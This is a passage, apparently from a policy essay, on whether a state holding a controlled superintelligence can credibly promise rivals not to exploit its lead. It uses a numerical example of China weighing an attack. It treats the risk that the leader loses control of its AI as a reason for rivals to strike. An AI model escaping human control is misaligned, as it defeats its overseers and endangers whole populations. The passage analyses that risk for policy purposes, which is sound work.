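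Once a state has built and controlled a superintelligence, the danger of accidents during the race no longer gives it a reason to leave its rivals alone, but the harm it would suffer in a war still might. Delaney points out that a state could be certain to win a conflict and still lose a lot by fighting it. Attacking China might divert resources from rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and put some American cities at risk. The president would have the most freedom to break a promise if AI made victory certain and these losses small.

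The risk that the leader will lose control of its AI also gives rivals a reason to attack, and a promise not to exploit a lead cannot remove that reason. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's model, the rival would accept up to a 10% chance of exploitation rather than go to war. Suppose losing control of an American system would be as bad for China as exploitation, and China thinks there is a 12% chance that control will be lost. Even if China were certain that no president would ever exploit the lead, it would still prefer to attack. To prevent an attack, the United States would have to show that it was developing AI more safely, or agree not to build the system.
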